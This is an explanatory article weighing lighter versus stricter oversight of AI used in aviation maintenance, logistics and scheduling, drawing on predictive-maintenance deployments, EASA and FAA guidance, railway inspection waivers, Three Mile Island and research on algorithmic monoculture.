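# Safety risks of AI in maintenance, logistics and scheduling

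## What support functions are and how AI is used in them

Support functions, such as maintenance, logistics and scheduling, keep an operation going without directly controlling it. For example, a mechanic changes a pump on an aircraft, a clerk orders the pump, and a planner finds a night when the aircraft can stay on the ground. Many organisations now use AI for parts of this work. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (Jamshidi, Kim and Arif, 2025) lists uses in car-factory robots, wind-turbine gearboxes and the cooling systems of large computers. Airlines and air forces run similar models on their aircraft.

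A mistake in this work can take a long time to do harm. Suppose an airline inspects a metal fitting under the cabin floor for corrosion every two years. It buys a model that uses each aircraft's flying history to estimate how corroded the fitting is. The airline lets its planners postpone the inspection when the estimate is low. For one aircraft the estimate is too low, so the planners postpone the inspection by a year. The corrosion keeps thinning the metal, and the fitting breaks in flight. This airline is invented, but EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, uses "usage-driven" corrosion inspections as a worked example in its concept paper on machine learning.

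The fault went unnoticed for most of that year while the model ran normally, the paperwork showed no overdue inspection, and the aircraft flew. Engineers call a fault latent when it stays unnoticed until other conditions turn it into a failure. Many people would not think of the model as a safety system because it never touched the controls.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can directly cause death, serious injury or major damage. Most of the disagreement about support AI is about what counts as "directly". If a flight-control computer fails, the aircraft may be out of control within seconds. The corrosion model can also contribute to a crash, but only after a planner acts on its estimate, nobody inspects the fitting, and the metal has had time to weaken. One can see these extra steps as protection, since each gives somebody a chance to notice the problem, or as the reason nobody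 is watching for it.

Organisations usually decide how strictly to check a system, part or task by giving it a criticality classification, a grade based on how bad its failure would be. Aircraft designers, for instance, sort failures on a scale from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", and demand far more evidence at the top of the scale than at the bottom. A part can have a very different grade from the software used to maintain it. A fitting under an aircraft's floor may be graded near the top while the program that schedules its inspections has a low grade, or none, because it counts as planning software.

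### The jobs AI does

The oldest way to maintain a machine is to run it until it breaks. Preventive maintenance replaces or inspects parts at fixed intervals, which avoids many breakdowns but also means taking apart a lot of healthy equipment. Most of the AI in this field is used for predictive maintenance, which means doing the work when it is predicted to be needed. The appeal of predictive maintenance is largely financial. Jamshidi and colleagues put maintenance at 15 to 60 percent of the cost of the goods a plant produces, depending on the industry.

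Predictions start with condition monitoring, which means measuring equipment in service (vibration, temperature, metal particles in the oil) to find signs of damage. The simplest use of these measurements is to detect a fault that already exists. For example, a model learns the normal vibration pattern of a healthy gearbox and flags departures from it.

Prognostics goes further and predicts when equipment will fail, from data on its condition and use. The usual target is remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of cycles a part has left before it no longer does its job. A part's RUL can't be known for certain until it has failed, so developers collect past sensor readings along with records of breakdowns and repairs. They cut the readings into short overlapping windows and train a model to predict, from each window, how much life the part had left.

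Instead of estimating remaining useful life (RUL), a model can forecast the sensor readings themselves, and the developer sets a threshold beyond which the forecast counts as a fault. It can also estimate the probability that the part will fail within a stated period. A planner told that a bearing has 60 flights left can plan around that date, but one told that the same bearing has a 5 percent chance of failing in the next 30 flights has to decide whether to accept the risk. According to Jamshidi and colleagues, RUL is a much more common output, and few researchers have studied the probability that a machine will run for a given period without failing.

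*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports on a contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. For one of the test problems, aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace supplied a network that estimates a component's remaining useful life (RUL). Collins says these estimates help people inspect components by hand and help planners schedule repairs and replacements. It said it offered the network because safety-critical aircraft functions need strict approval, though this network does a support job.

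Inspecting images is a more familiar use of AI. EASA gives the example of thermography, in which an inspector warms a part of the aircraft and photographs it with an infrared camera in a colder room. Damaged areas store and conduct heat differently, so water trapped inside a honeycomb panel shows up in the picture. The proposed system would mark suspicious areas and give the type and severity of the damage. It could also look up earlier repairs at that spot and the largest damage the manufacturer allows there, which inspectors now have to find in handbooks. EASA expects more consistent results than people get on their own, because much maintenance happens at night and attention drifts.

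Such a model has to learn particular structures, materials and kinds of damage, however, and EASA would restrict each version to the structures it suits. EASA would also require the operator to show that the model correctly classifies a standard set of samples defined by the aircraft's manufacturer, much as technicians now calibrate test equipment on pieces with artificial defects. This test is sensible, but it covers only the defects the manufacturer thought to include.

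Language models search manuals and repair records for the passage a mechanic needs. Forecasting tools estimate how many of each spare part a warehouse should hold. Scheduling software matches repairs to hangar space, tools and qualified staff, and builds crew rosters that must stay within limits on working hours.

An error in aircraft load planning affects the very next flight. To find the aircraft's centre of gravity, a program multiplies each weight on board (passengers, cargo, fuel) by its distance from a reference point, adds up the products and divides by the total weight. The centre of gravity must stay within limits for the pilots to keep control. The arithmetic is ordinary, but AI is used to estimate the weights or choose where each container goes.

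### Recent deployments

On October 20, 2026 Boeing announced Dataliner, which Boeing (2026) calls an "AI-powered data intelligence platform" for airlines. Boeing developed it with Microsoft, partly on Azure AI Foundry. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Boeing lance Dataliner, une nouvelle plateforme d'IA pour la maintenance aéronautique* (2026), Dataliner is meant to bring together technical and operational data from an airline's whole fleet, improve maintenance planning, anticipate repairs and identify emerging risks. These are Boeing's claims for a new product that has no operating record yet. The German trade site airliners.de reports in *Boeing stellt KI-Datenplattform Dataliner für Airlines vor* that Boeing also says the data stay with each airline.

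Dataliner will also be the common base for Boeing's other maintenance software, including its fault alerts and digital manuals. That should make the tools easier to keep consistent, but a wrong record in the shared data could turn up in several of them at once. A mechanic who checked one tool against another would then find that they agree.

Other recent deployments cover most of the jobs above:

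- Boeing has built an Aircraft Data Reasoner for the C-17 military transport, which monitors the health of components in near real time. Boeing (2026) claims that it keeps aircraft available and lowers the risk of a failure far from base.
- Aer Lingus, the Irish airline, is bringing a planning tool called AISmartPlan into its operations, according to Aviation Week's *Aer Lingus Accelerates AI-Powered Maintenance Planning*.
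- A manual-search product, webAI Frontline, holds 34,000 pages on a tablet that works offline. AirPro News' *WebAI Frontline Cuts Aircraft Manual Search To 20 Minutes* (2026) reports that it cut the searching for an engine change from 16 hours. This too is best read as a maker's claim, and it is a claim about speed. How often the search brings up the wrong page is a separate matter.
- Safran, the French engine maker, has signed a memorandum with Singapore's Economic Development Board to set up a subsidiary for automated digital inspection, as Comoglio (2026), in *Safran Opens AI Centre Of Excellence In Singapore For MRO*, reported. The abbreviation stands for maintenance, repair and overhaul.

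### Four kinds of error

Support AI can go wrong in a great many ways, but four basic errors cover most of what matters to an operation.

A missed detection is a real fault that an inspection or a model fails to report, so a damaged part stays in service. A false alarm is a reported fault that does not exist. Mechanics then open up a healthy machine and may put it back together badly, and after enough false alarms they may stop taking real ones seriously. Wrong data or a wrong part causes harm even when people do their jobs properly. For example, a mechanic tightens a bolt to the wrong figure shown on the screen, or a pilot sets up the take-off for a weight the aircraft does not have. With wrong timing, the task is right but comes too late, after the part has failed or the crew has grown too tired to do it well.

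Reducing one of the first two errors tends to increase the other. A developer who lowers the threshold for an alert will catch more real faults but cause more false alarms, and raising the threshold does the reverse. Where to set it depends partly on the consequences of each error. Every false alarm causes the airline a delay or an expense, while a missed detection has no consequences until something breaks.

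For its fault-alert service, Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* lists a 64 percent cut in average delay time, $1.2 million in monthly savings, 156 consecutive days of perfect technical dispatch reliability and more than 44 million flights monitored. None of these figures measures how often the service misses a fault, and all of them could be true of a fleet with an undetected crack growing in one of its aircraft.

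### Adding information, ordering work and replacing a task

The harm an error can do depends heavily on what the organisation lets the AI's output determine. Boeing's alert service, for example, does three quite different things, according to the company.

The service gives mechanics additional information by monitoring an aircraft during flight and sending faults and predictive alerts to the ground before landing. If the mechanics still carry out every scheduled inspection, a missed detection leaves them, at least in principle, no worse off than they were without the software.

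It also helps set the order of work. The service recommends fixes based on what worked elsewhere in the fleet, and its alerts go straight into the systems airlines use to manage maintenance, so a team can have parts and labour ready when the aircraft arrives. A wrong recommendation sends the team to the wrong component and may delay the other work they would have done that night.

On some fleets, the monitoring service replaces a required task. Boeing says regulators have approved it for performing scheduled maintenance based on an aircraft's actual condition instead of at fixed inspection intervals. A maintenance credit is a regulator's permission to drop, change or delay a required task because a monitoring system covers it. Under such a credit, the absence of an alert is treated as evidence that the part is sound. A missed detection is then much more serious, because the inspection that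 might have caught the fault may no longer take place on its usual date.

Image inspection raises the same issue when a camera and an AI model replace a human inspector. Guidance from EUROCAE (2026), a European body that writes aviation standards, covers the equivalence of automated and traditional visual inspections.

EASA makes a similar distinction at the lower end of its scheme. A Level 1A system gives a maintenance engineer extra information without suggesting any action, and a Level 1B system supports the engineer's decision. The corrosion example is Level 1A. The thermography example is Level 1B because the system would help the inspector decide whether a structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer look or a repair before the aircraft flies again. The inspector would still make the final decision and sign for it. EASA writes that going beyond this would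 mean changing both the current philosophy of maintenance and the rules. A proposed Issue 03 of the paper, published for consultation, extends the scheme to Level 3, "advanced automation".

These levels describe how people and machines divide the work. EASA treats the severity of a mistake separately, as criticality. A system that estimates corrosion can therefore be at the lowest level even when it assesses a part whose failure would bring down the aircraft.

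The categories can also shift as people get used to a tool, and one meant to assist a decision may in practice be making it on a busy night shift. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, including when it flags nothing. EASA expects some of this with image inspection, where inspectors who trust the system "may not check as thoroughly as today" if it marks a detail as harmless. The agency adds that many inspections exist to catch damage before it grows to a critical size, so a miss can affect safety even when a person signs the form. It also notes that airlines already have safety management systems for human weaknesses of this kind.

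People disagree about whether the word "support" leads organisations and regulators to give these systems too little oversight. Some argue that light oversight is enough because qualified staff and existing checks stand between the software and the operation. Others argue that support AI should face the same scrutiny as a safety-critical system because its errors can lead to the same accidents. A third group would ignore the label and grade each use by the worst that an error in it could cause. Much of the evidence for choosing between these views comes from accidents that did not involve AI, in which ordinary mistakes in maintenance, loading or planning led to harm in the same ways an AI error could.

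## The case for lighter oversight of support AI

People who favour light oversight accept that support AI will make mistakes. They point out that a bad forecast or repair plan has to get past other people before it can hurt anyone, and that those people already work under strict rules. Approving the software as if it flew the aircraft would add cost and delay, and mechanics could wait years for a tool that finds faults early.

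Airlines and manufacturers come closest to holding this view, and some regulators hold parts of it. The most detailed support comes from Meissner, Pohya and colleagues (2025), researchers at the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta Air Lines. In *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation*, they reviewed the rules on whether a monitoring system may take over a scheduled maintenance task. They want a clear route to approval, which they say large aeroplanes lack. This is a narrower aim than light oversight, but their evidence on how maintenance works today is still the best available for the lighter-oversight case.

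### The people between the software and the aircraft

An AI tool that predicts faults does not repair an aircraft or certify it as fit to fly. Under European Union rules, only approved organisations may maintain airliners, and their staff must be qualified and follow approved methods. After the work, a qualified person must issue a release-to-service certificate. These requirements still apply when an AI tool helps plan the work. If the tool wrongly predicts that a pump is failing, a mechanic tests the pump and finds no fault. If it wrongly predicts that the pump is healthy, the scheduled check is still due. Meissner and colleagues add that operators must be free to opt out of a monitoring system, so the traditional tasks must remain available as a fallback.

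Practitioners also see AI as an addition to existing safeguards. In Business Aviation Insider's *Predictive AI Systems Could Revolutionize Aviation Maintenance* (2024), Len Beauchemin of AeroTechna Solutions recommends AI as a complement to an effective scheduled programme and says it must never lower today's level of airworthiness. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) reports that about 240 aviation professionals who met in Brussels in the summer of 2026 repeatedly described AI as an extra layer on top of existing safety barriers. They suggested running a new tool alongside the established process, comparing the two, and widening its use in stages instead of waiting for a complete certification scheme. Most of their discussion concerned software that analyses safety reports and operating data, so it applies to maintenance only by extension.

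The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has another reason to start with lighter oversight. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes gaining experience with AI in lower-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. It warns that undue burdens on lower-risk uses would raise costs and keep regulators from gaining the experience they need to judge the hard cases. A subcommittee of the agency's advisers had already asked for a phased plan that would speed up lower-risk uses, according to an FAA briefing (2023).

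The roadmap only partly supports the case for lighter oversight, though. The FAA wrote it mainly for AI aboard aircraft and lists maintenance among existing uses. It also sorts risk by the consequences of a failure, and a failure of the corrosion model could cause a crash.

### Most inspections find nothing

*From Aircraft Health Monitoring to Aircraft Health Management* (2023), by the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reports that more than 70 percent of an average operator's scheduled fault-finding tasks turn up no fault. It also estimates that predictive maintenance could save around $3 billion a year. *Maintenance of Tomorrow* (Weiss, 2018) puts the share of tasks that find no fault at about 90 percent for aircraft systems (as opposed to structures). Oliver Weiss, an Airbus maintenance engineer and later a co-author of the 2025 review, told his audience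 that "the best scheduled maintenance task is the one which does not exist".

Cost is not the only argument for fewer inspections, since every inspection gives somebody a chance to break something. Meissner and colleagues list the usual errors: unsecured panels, wrong parts, overtightened bolts and tools left inside. IATA likewise criticises the old belief that more maintenance always makes an aircraft more reliable, because unnecessary work introduces failures into systems that were running well. It adds that about 89 percent of functional failures in complex machines follow no clear pattern of ageing, a conclusion drawn from aircraft in service by 1980. Replacing a part on a fixed date does little to prevent a failure that is equally likely at any age.

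Weiss gives an example of an alternative to fixed replacement dates. A fuel tank inerting system feeds nitrogen-enriched air into an aircraft's tanks to reduce the risk of an explosion. One of its modules wears out, and airlines replace it at a set interval whatever its condition. Sensors already measure the oxygen that gets through the module, and Weiss proposes sending their readings to the ground on each flight. An alert when oxygen passes 6 percent would give planners time to book the replacement before the aircraft's own warning appears at 9 percent. The alert uses a simple threshold, not machine learning, but it could also catch a module that wears out long before its replacement date.

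However, the no-finding figures are weaker evidence than their users suggest. If one fitting in 1,000 has a crack, a perfect inspection of all of them finds nothing 99.9 percent of the time but still keeps the cracked one from breaking in flight. To judge whether a task is wasteful, an airline has to know how bad the fault would be and how often the task catches it, and neither IATA's 70 percent nor Weiss's 90 percent includes that information.

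### How good the human check is

A fair test of a model compares it with the people who do the job now, and people miss things. In the research collected by Meissner and colleagues, one method of estimating human error gives a nominal error rate of 0.7 to 4.5 percent for a routine, highly practised, quick task that needs little skill. The nominal rate makes no allowance for bad conditions such as cold hands, fumes or poor light, which would raise it.

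Spotting damage by eye is harder. In one set of experiments, inspectors found about 70 percent of small dents on dirty, badly lit surfaces and up to 96 percent of larger dents on clean, well-lit ones. Other researchers found detection rates from 70 percent in the worst case to 98 percent in ideal conditions, depending on the inspector's speed, visual clutter and the direction of scanning. When inspectors have more time, misses fall quickly at first and then level off, while false alarms keep rising steadily.

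The two rates measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The nominal rate is the chance of getting a simple task wrong, while the detection rate is the chance of seeing a dent, which a careful person can miss even when following every step correctly. Results for dents also don't carry over to gearbox vibration or cracks inside metal. Still, the two rates show that the reliability of a human check can range from near-certainty to missing almost a third of dents.

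### What a second check adds

Suppose an inspection misses 10 percent of faults and a model misses 5 percent. If the airline uses both and repairs any fault that either one reports, a fault goes unrepaired only when both miss it. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the model makes a miss by the inspector no more likely, both will miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent, of faults. The inspection alone would miss twenty times as many.

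The strongest argument for lighter oversight is that even a poor model that missed half of all faults would cut the total from 10 percent to 5. Requiring years of proof before switching it on therefore seems hard to justify.

But the misses may not be independent. A tiny dent on a dirty panel is hard for both a camera and a person to see. Suppose inspectors miss 60 percent of the faults that the model missed, instead of the usual 10 percent. Then 0.05 × 0.60 = 3 percent of faults get through, six times the 0.5 percent expected if the misses were independent, but still far fewer than the 10 percent that get through with inspection alone. If the model replaces the inspection, 5 percent get through, which is also an improvement as long as the model's 5 percent miss rate is accurate.

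The table gives the number of faults that get through out of every 1,000, with a worse model for comparison. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Check in use | Model misses 5% | Model misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection alone (misses 10%) | 100 | 100 |
| Both, with independent misses | 5 | 20 |
| Both, with inspectors missing 60% of the faults the model missed | 30 | 120 |
| Model alone | 50 | 200 |

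The worse model, which misses 20 percent of faults, still helps if inspectors work as they did before, because they still catch everything they used to catch. Inspectors who miss 100 faults in 1,000 on their own would miss 120 of the same faults with its help only if they looked less hard, as automation bias would lead one to expect. The airline ends up worse off than with no model once inspectors overlook more than half of the 200 faults this model misses. That can't happen with the 5 percent model, because even inspectors who stopped looking altogether would let through only 50.

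Inspectors can safely relax only if the model is good enough, and an airline that installed it without testing does not know whether it is. False alarms also add up when a report from either the inspection or the model sends a mechanic to open the machine. If the inspection raises a false alarm on 2 percent of sound parts and the model on 3 percent, and the two are independent, mechanics will disturb nearly 5 percent of sound parts, with the risks that IATA describes.

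### What delay costs

Supporters also argue that slow approval leaves faults in place that a machine would have found. American railways are a well-documented example. Their track-measuring equipment uses lasers and other sensors and need not involve AI, but the dispute is about when a machine may take over part of an inspector's job.

US rules require people to inspect track by eye, usually twice a week on busy lines. BNSF, a large freight railway, began testing automated inspection from unmanned rail cars in 2014. By BNSF's own count, manual inspections detected 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the automated system detected 4.54, according to the Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *BNSF Railway Company v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2023). In a test programme that began in 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railways, found that the machines identified 200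 defects for every one that people saw.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) let BNSF cut visual inspections on some routes but refused in March 2022 to add more routes, because an advisory committee was still studying the question. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that the agency wanted a "belt and suspenders" approach. The court found that the FRA had barely explained its refusal and sent the decision back. The FRA refused again, and the Fifth Circuit (2024) held the second refusal arbitrary as well. By then the committee had ended its work without agreement. In December 2025 the FRA (2025) granted a five-year waiver open to all railways, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes as a "long overdue" opportunity.

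Yet BNSF could have run its measuring cars wherever it liked throughout those years. The court noted that the rules let railways add automated checks to the visual ones. They needed permission only to do fewer visual inspections. The delay mainly kept them from saving on labour, which affects safety indirectly, since a railway that can't cut one kind of inspection has less reason to pay for another. Trains reports that the industry also argues that inspectors with fewer routine rounds could go where the machines have found problems and spend more time on switches and rail joints.

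The ratio of 200 to 1 also needs careful interpretation. The track workers' union says that automated inspection can detect only 26 percent of track-related defects and that only a person can detect the rest, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). The union has an interest in protecting jobs and BNSF has an interest in cutting costs, but both figures could be right. The cars measure the geometry of the track, such as the spacing and level of the rails, and find geometry faults that visual inspection misses. They miss every defect that doesn't affect geometry, which leaves visual inspection as the only check for those defects.

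In aviation the delay has a different cause. Meissner and colleagues attribute it partly to missing guidance. The FAA lists what a monitoring system must address before it can replace a scheduled task but leaves the detail to manufacturers, and an international policy board requires the system to be "effective" without defining how to measure effectiveness. Developers therefore keep mostly to non-critical systems or to work that no scheduled task covered. Clearer criteria would speed up approval without lowering the standard, so asking for them is different from asking for less oversight.

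### When the argument holds

The layered-checks argument holds as long as the organisation keeps every existing check, the checks fail independently, and people keep using the tool as they did at the start.

Supporters of lighter oversight plan to break the rule about removing checks. Weiss's diagram of future maintenance shows scheduled checks "reduced or removed", and the review by Meissner and colleagues is meant to help automation replace scheduled tasks. This change may well be an improvement, but it moves the airline to the bottom row of the table, where safety depends entirely on the model's rate of missed detections. A regulator asked for a maintenance credit then has good reason to want proof of that rate.

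Inspectors and a model can easily lose their independence from each other by accident. A model trained on past inspection records also learns the inspectors' mistakes, because a dent they overlooked is recorded as sound metal. Inspectors who see the model's verdict first may also defer to it too readily, which is known as automation bias. Asking them to record their findings before they see the model's output would help with automation bias but not with the mistakes in the training data. How often people catch a model's errors has to be measured.

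Models may get worse as aircraft, procedures or reporting habits change, and the Flight Safety Foundation recommends scheduled reviews and set triggers for retraining. The FRA put a stricter safeguard in its waiver for railways, which had asked to cut visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month. The agency allowed once a week, with an automated run at least monthly. If the automated runs find more than 2 defects per 100 miles, or more than 0.1 of the most serious kind per 100 miles, the railway must return to full visual inspection from the following week. The agency also wrote that it still needs data to confirm the industry's claim that automated inspection leads to earlier repairs.

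Norfolk Southern, another freight railway, holds this waiver for its line through Altoona, Pennsylvania. It told the Altoona Mirror in October 2026 that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the automated system only to supplement them. The railway can halve those inspections without applying again as long as it stays within the defect limits.

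## The case for overseeing support AI as a safety system

The layered-checks argument holds only while the checks behind the software still catch its mistakes. Supporters of overseeing support AI as a safety system doubt that an organisation can tell when those checks have stopped working. They want a corrosion model to face the same testing, incident reporting and independent review as a flight-control computer, because an error in either can bring down the aircraft. Most of their evidence is older than the technology, and none of the accidents in it involved AI.

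### Latent conditions

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the British psychologist James Reason distinguished two ways in which people contribute to disasters. An active failure does harm almost at once and usually comes from someone at the front line, such as a pilot or a control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action that leaves a dormant weakness, as the postponed corrosion inspection did. Reason thought people far from the controls were the most likely source of latent failures, and he included maintenance staff among them, along with designers, managers and regulators.

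Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called these hidden weaknesses latent conditions and gave "untrustworthy alarms and indicators" as one example. A model that never flags a certain kind of crack fits that description. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. An accident happens only when the holes in many slices line up. A latent condition can leave a lasting hole in one defence. It can also create time pressure, understaffing or fatigue, which lead people to make mistakes elsewhere. On a short-staffed night shift, the inspection and the second look at the model's output may both get worse, and their misses are then no longer independent.

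Reason's numbers came from a nuclear power industry body with member companies in the United States and abroad. It analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Operators initiated only about 8 percent of them, and most of the rest came from maintenance-related work or managers' decisions. Deficient planning or scheduling accounted for about 20 of the 387. These counts show that support work can start serious events, but not how often it does, because they cover one industry four decades ago and depend on what analysts classified as a root cause.

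Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators can nearly always find an earlier decision that contributed to an accident, even if nobody could have picked it out beforehand. In 1990, Reason wrote that his idea would fail if people could identify latent failures only in retrospect. By 2000 he was more confident, and held that organisations can find and fix latent conditions before an accident. Strict oversight of support AI is justified only if organisations can do this.

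### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the accident began in the "secondary, non-nuclear section of the plant", where the main pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators. A relief valve then opened to lower pressure in the reactor's cooling system and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. For more than two hours the operators did not recognise that they were losing coolant.

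The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that the condensate polishers, which clean the water on its way back to the steam generators, had probably started the accident. The plant had classified neither the polishers nor the relief valve as "safety-related".

Equipment without that label needed no review during licensing and no backup, did not have to be testable, and was not ordinarily inspected by the NRC. There were no precise criteria for assigning the label. The company that ran the plant made the first decision, and the NRC approved it.

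The relief valve was not classed as safety-related because a block valve behind it could stop the flow, and the block valve was not classed as safety-related because the relief valve stood in front of it. The commission blamed such "artificial categories" for the NRC missing important safety issues and for the industry equating compliance with the rules with safe operation.

Support AI could fall into the same gap. An airline might give its corrosion model a low grade because inspectors will look at the fitting anyway, and later cut the inspections because the model covers every aircraft. Each decision seems reasonable on its own, but together they leave the fitting without any check held to a high standard.

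The accident is weaker evidence that a strict label helps. The commission also found poor reporting and follow-up of problems in equipment that the plant had classed as safety-related. Valves in the emergency feedwater system that should have been open were closed on the day of the accident, and staff may have left them closed during a routine test two days earlier. A higher grade for the polishers would have helped only if the plant had then done the extra work properly.

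### Faults that nobody traces to their cause

Maintenance errors are harder to trace than flight-control errors, which usually become apparent quickly and leave investigators knowing where to look. In *Latent Failures in the Hangar*, Hobbs (2004) notes that a maintenance error may have no effect for months or years. In the worst case he gives, a Boeing 747 flew for seven years after an improper repair to its rear pressure bulkhead. The bulkhead then failed, causing the deadliest crash ever to involve a single aircraft. No AI was involved. Hobbs also quotes a manager who said that some errors were discovered more than two and a half years later, when the mechanics had forgotten what happened.

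Many smaller errors are never recorded. In a 1998 survey of Australian maintenance engineers, more than 60 percent said they had corrected a colleague's mistake without documenting it. These corrections made the aircraft safer, but the organisation learned nothing about how often such mistakes happen.

AI could improve this, since software can store every estimate along with the data and model version behind it, which a paper signature can't do. But somebody has to require the storage, keep the old versions and compare the estimates with what mechanics later find, and a low grade gives nobody a reason to pay for that work. Even a complete log may not be enough. Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, and one thought it almost impossible to work back from a bad AI outcome to the change that would prevent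 the next one.

### One model for a whole fleet

If twenty aircraft have the same fault and each check independently misses it 5 percent of the time, one aircraft on average goes undetected. The airline learns of the fault from the other nineteen, so it can open up the whole fleet for inspection and find the one it missed.

Now suppose one model serves all twenty aircraft. It always detects nineteen of every twenty kinds of fault and never detects the other, whichever aircraft has it. The average number of missed aircraft is still one, because a 5 percent chance of missing all twenty gives 0.05 × 20 = 1. But the spread of outcomes is very different, as these invented figures show.

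| Twenty aircraft with the same fault | Independent misses | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number missed | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the check misses none | 36% | 95% |
| Chance that the check misses all twenty | practically zero | 5% |

For most faults the shared model does better, finding the fault on all twenty aircraft nineteen times out of twenty. In the remaining case it misses the fault on all twenty, which keep flying, and the first warning may be a failure in flight. Both checks have the same overall miss rate, 5 percent, so a regulator who wanted to tell them apart would have to check whether the misses cluster on particular kinds of fault.

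The example depends on the model missing every fault in its weak area. If it caught even one in ten, independently for each aircraft, the chance of missing all twenty would fall to 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent, so there would usually be an alert on at least one aircraft. The alert helps only if the airline then checks the others by some other method, because rerunning the same model would clear most of them.

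Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many institutions relying on one algorithm. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the worry in 2021 that when everybody uses the same model, its errors are perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Buying from several suppliers may not restore that benefit if their products share a component or training data, a concern that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces to work on foundation models, the large general models on which others build. Testing has not caught up with the problem even in fields with less at stake, such as fertilizer advice. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026), researchers measure the error of each advice system separately and pay less attention to what happens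 when many farms follow the same one.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against condemning shared algorithms by a quick analogy with agricultural monoculture, where one disease can destroy a uniform crop. They write about hiring, lending and criminal justice, and doubt that a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. In maintenance, a shared model has the advantage that one correction reaches every aircraft. Human inspectors also share blind spots when they follow the same manual. Hobbs describes wheel spacers that stick to the old wheel as it comes off, so that mechanics repeatedly fit the new wheel without the spacer.

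Measuring how much models' errors overlap takes judgement. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, points out that a claim of too much agreement needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and that many models get the difficult questions wrong together. Two models may both miss a hairline crack simply because it is small. The crack is there whatever the reason they missed it, but the reason affects the remedy. A second supplier can help with a flaw in one model's training, whereas a crack too small for the sensors calls for a different kind of inspection.

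Markets sometimes correct shared errors on their own. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines freight markets in which language models act for the shippers. The models agree to an extreme degree at first, but whether they keep agreeing depends on how prices, capacity and ratings respond. A crack under a cabin floor produces no such response until the metal breaks, so people have to look for the error and correct it.

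### A low grade that nobody corrects

The grade also determined what the company at Three Mile Island learned, because it did not require staff to report, resolve or track problems in equipment outside the safety class. The polishers had repeated problems in the 18 months before the accident, and the company took no effective steps to fix them. In November 1978 a mechanic mistook a switch on the polishers' electrical panel for a light switch and shut down the whole plant. The only corrective action, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, was to put a guard on the switch. Relief valves had also stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its other customers.

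The same could happen to a support model. Because its grade is low, nobody has to record its misses, so managers who later review the grade find no recorded misses and leave it unchanged. Suppose a model makes ten serious misses in a year, and each has a 5 percent chance of ending up in a report that names the model. The chance of a year with no reports is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent, so a clean record would be very weak evidence that the model was working. If each miss had a 90 percent chance of being reported, a clean year would be strong evidence. An earlier "no safety issue" label also preceded the crash of UPS Flight 2976, though AI was not involved.

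James Reason offered an explanation for why organisations rarely go back and check. Spending on production brings quick, clear results, while feedback about safety is intermittent, often misleading and perhaps compelling only after an accident. Boeing's figures for its alert service cover delays and savings but not missed faults, which fits that pattern.

A low grade may still be right, since a good model also produces few reports. But an organisation can't defend the grade by pointing to a lack of reports that the grade itself helped to cause.

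### Who holds the view

This view has more sympathisers than declared advocates, and safety researchers come closest to advocating it. One expert in the study by Hayes and Skogstad called the distinction between critical and other systems naive, because pilots come to rely on uncertified tools that they find more attractive than the certified ones. Hayes and Skogstad add that "backroom applications" of AI also deserve attention, which falls far short of demanding full certification. They spoke to only ten people, eight of them in Europe. The expert was also describing cockpits, so applying the point to a mechanic with a well-designed tablet is a plausible guess.

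People in the industry worry more often about skills. Ryan Kee, who heads maintenance strategy and technical operations at the regional airline CommuteAir, told Aviation Week he fears that people who lack the knowledge to understand AI's answers will overuse it. He wanted better-trained staff, not stricter approval. The American track workers' union wants to keep visual inspections, which protects a human check without making the software a safety system. EASA already grades severity separately, so its approach allows for an advisory tool that matters a great deal.

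The opposite assumption is easy to find. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) describes current machine-learning tools as "just more automation", which one might expect to have little effect on safety culture. It focuses on the assistants that may work alongside pilots and controllers in the next decade.

### If everything is critical

The main objection is that scrutiny is limited. If every parts forecast and manual search counts as safety-critical, inspectors have less time for the systems that can kill people within seconds, and the label no longer helps them decide where to look. Three Mile Island also supports this objection. The company did not have enough inspectors to carry out its own quality plan, even though the plan covered only the safety class. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit.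 With that many lit, one more would have given the operators very little information.

Advocates can reply that the cost of overseeing software depends on the number of models, while the cost of inspecting aircraft depends on the number of aircraft. One thorough test of a model covers every aircraft that uses it, so although sharing a model makes a blind spot dangerous, it also makes looking for one cheaper. This reply is good for a model that stays the same but weaker for one that its developer retrains every few months, or that each airline feeds different data, because every change may need another test.

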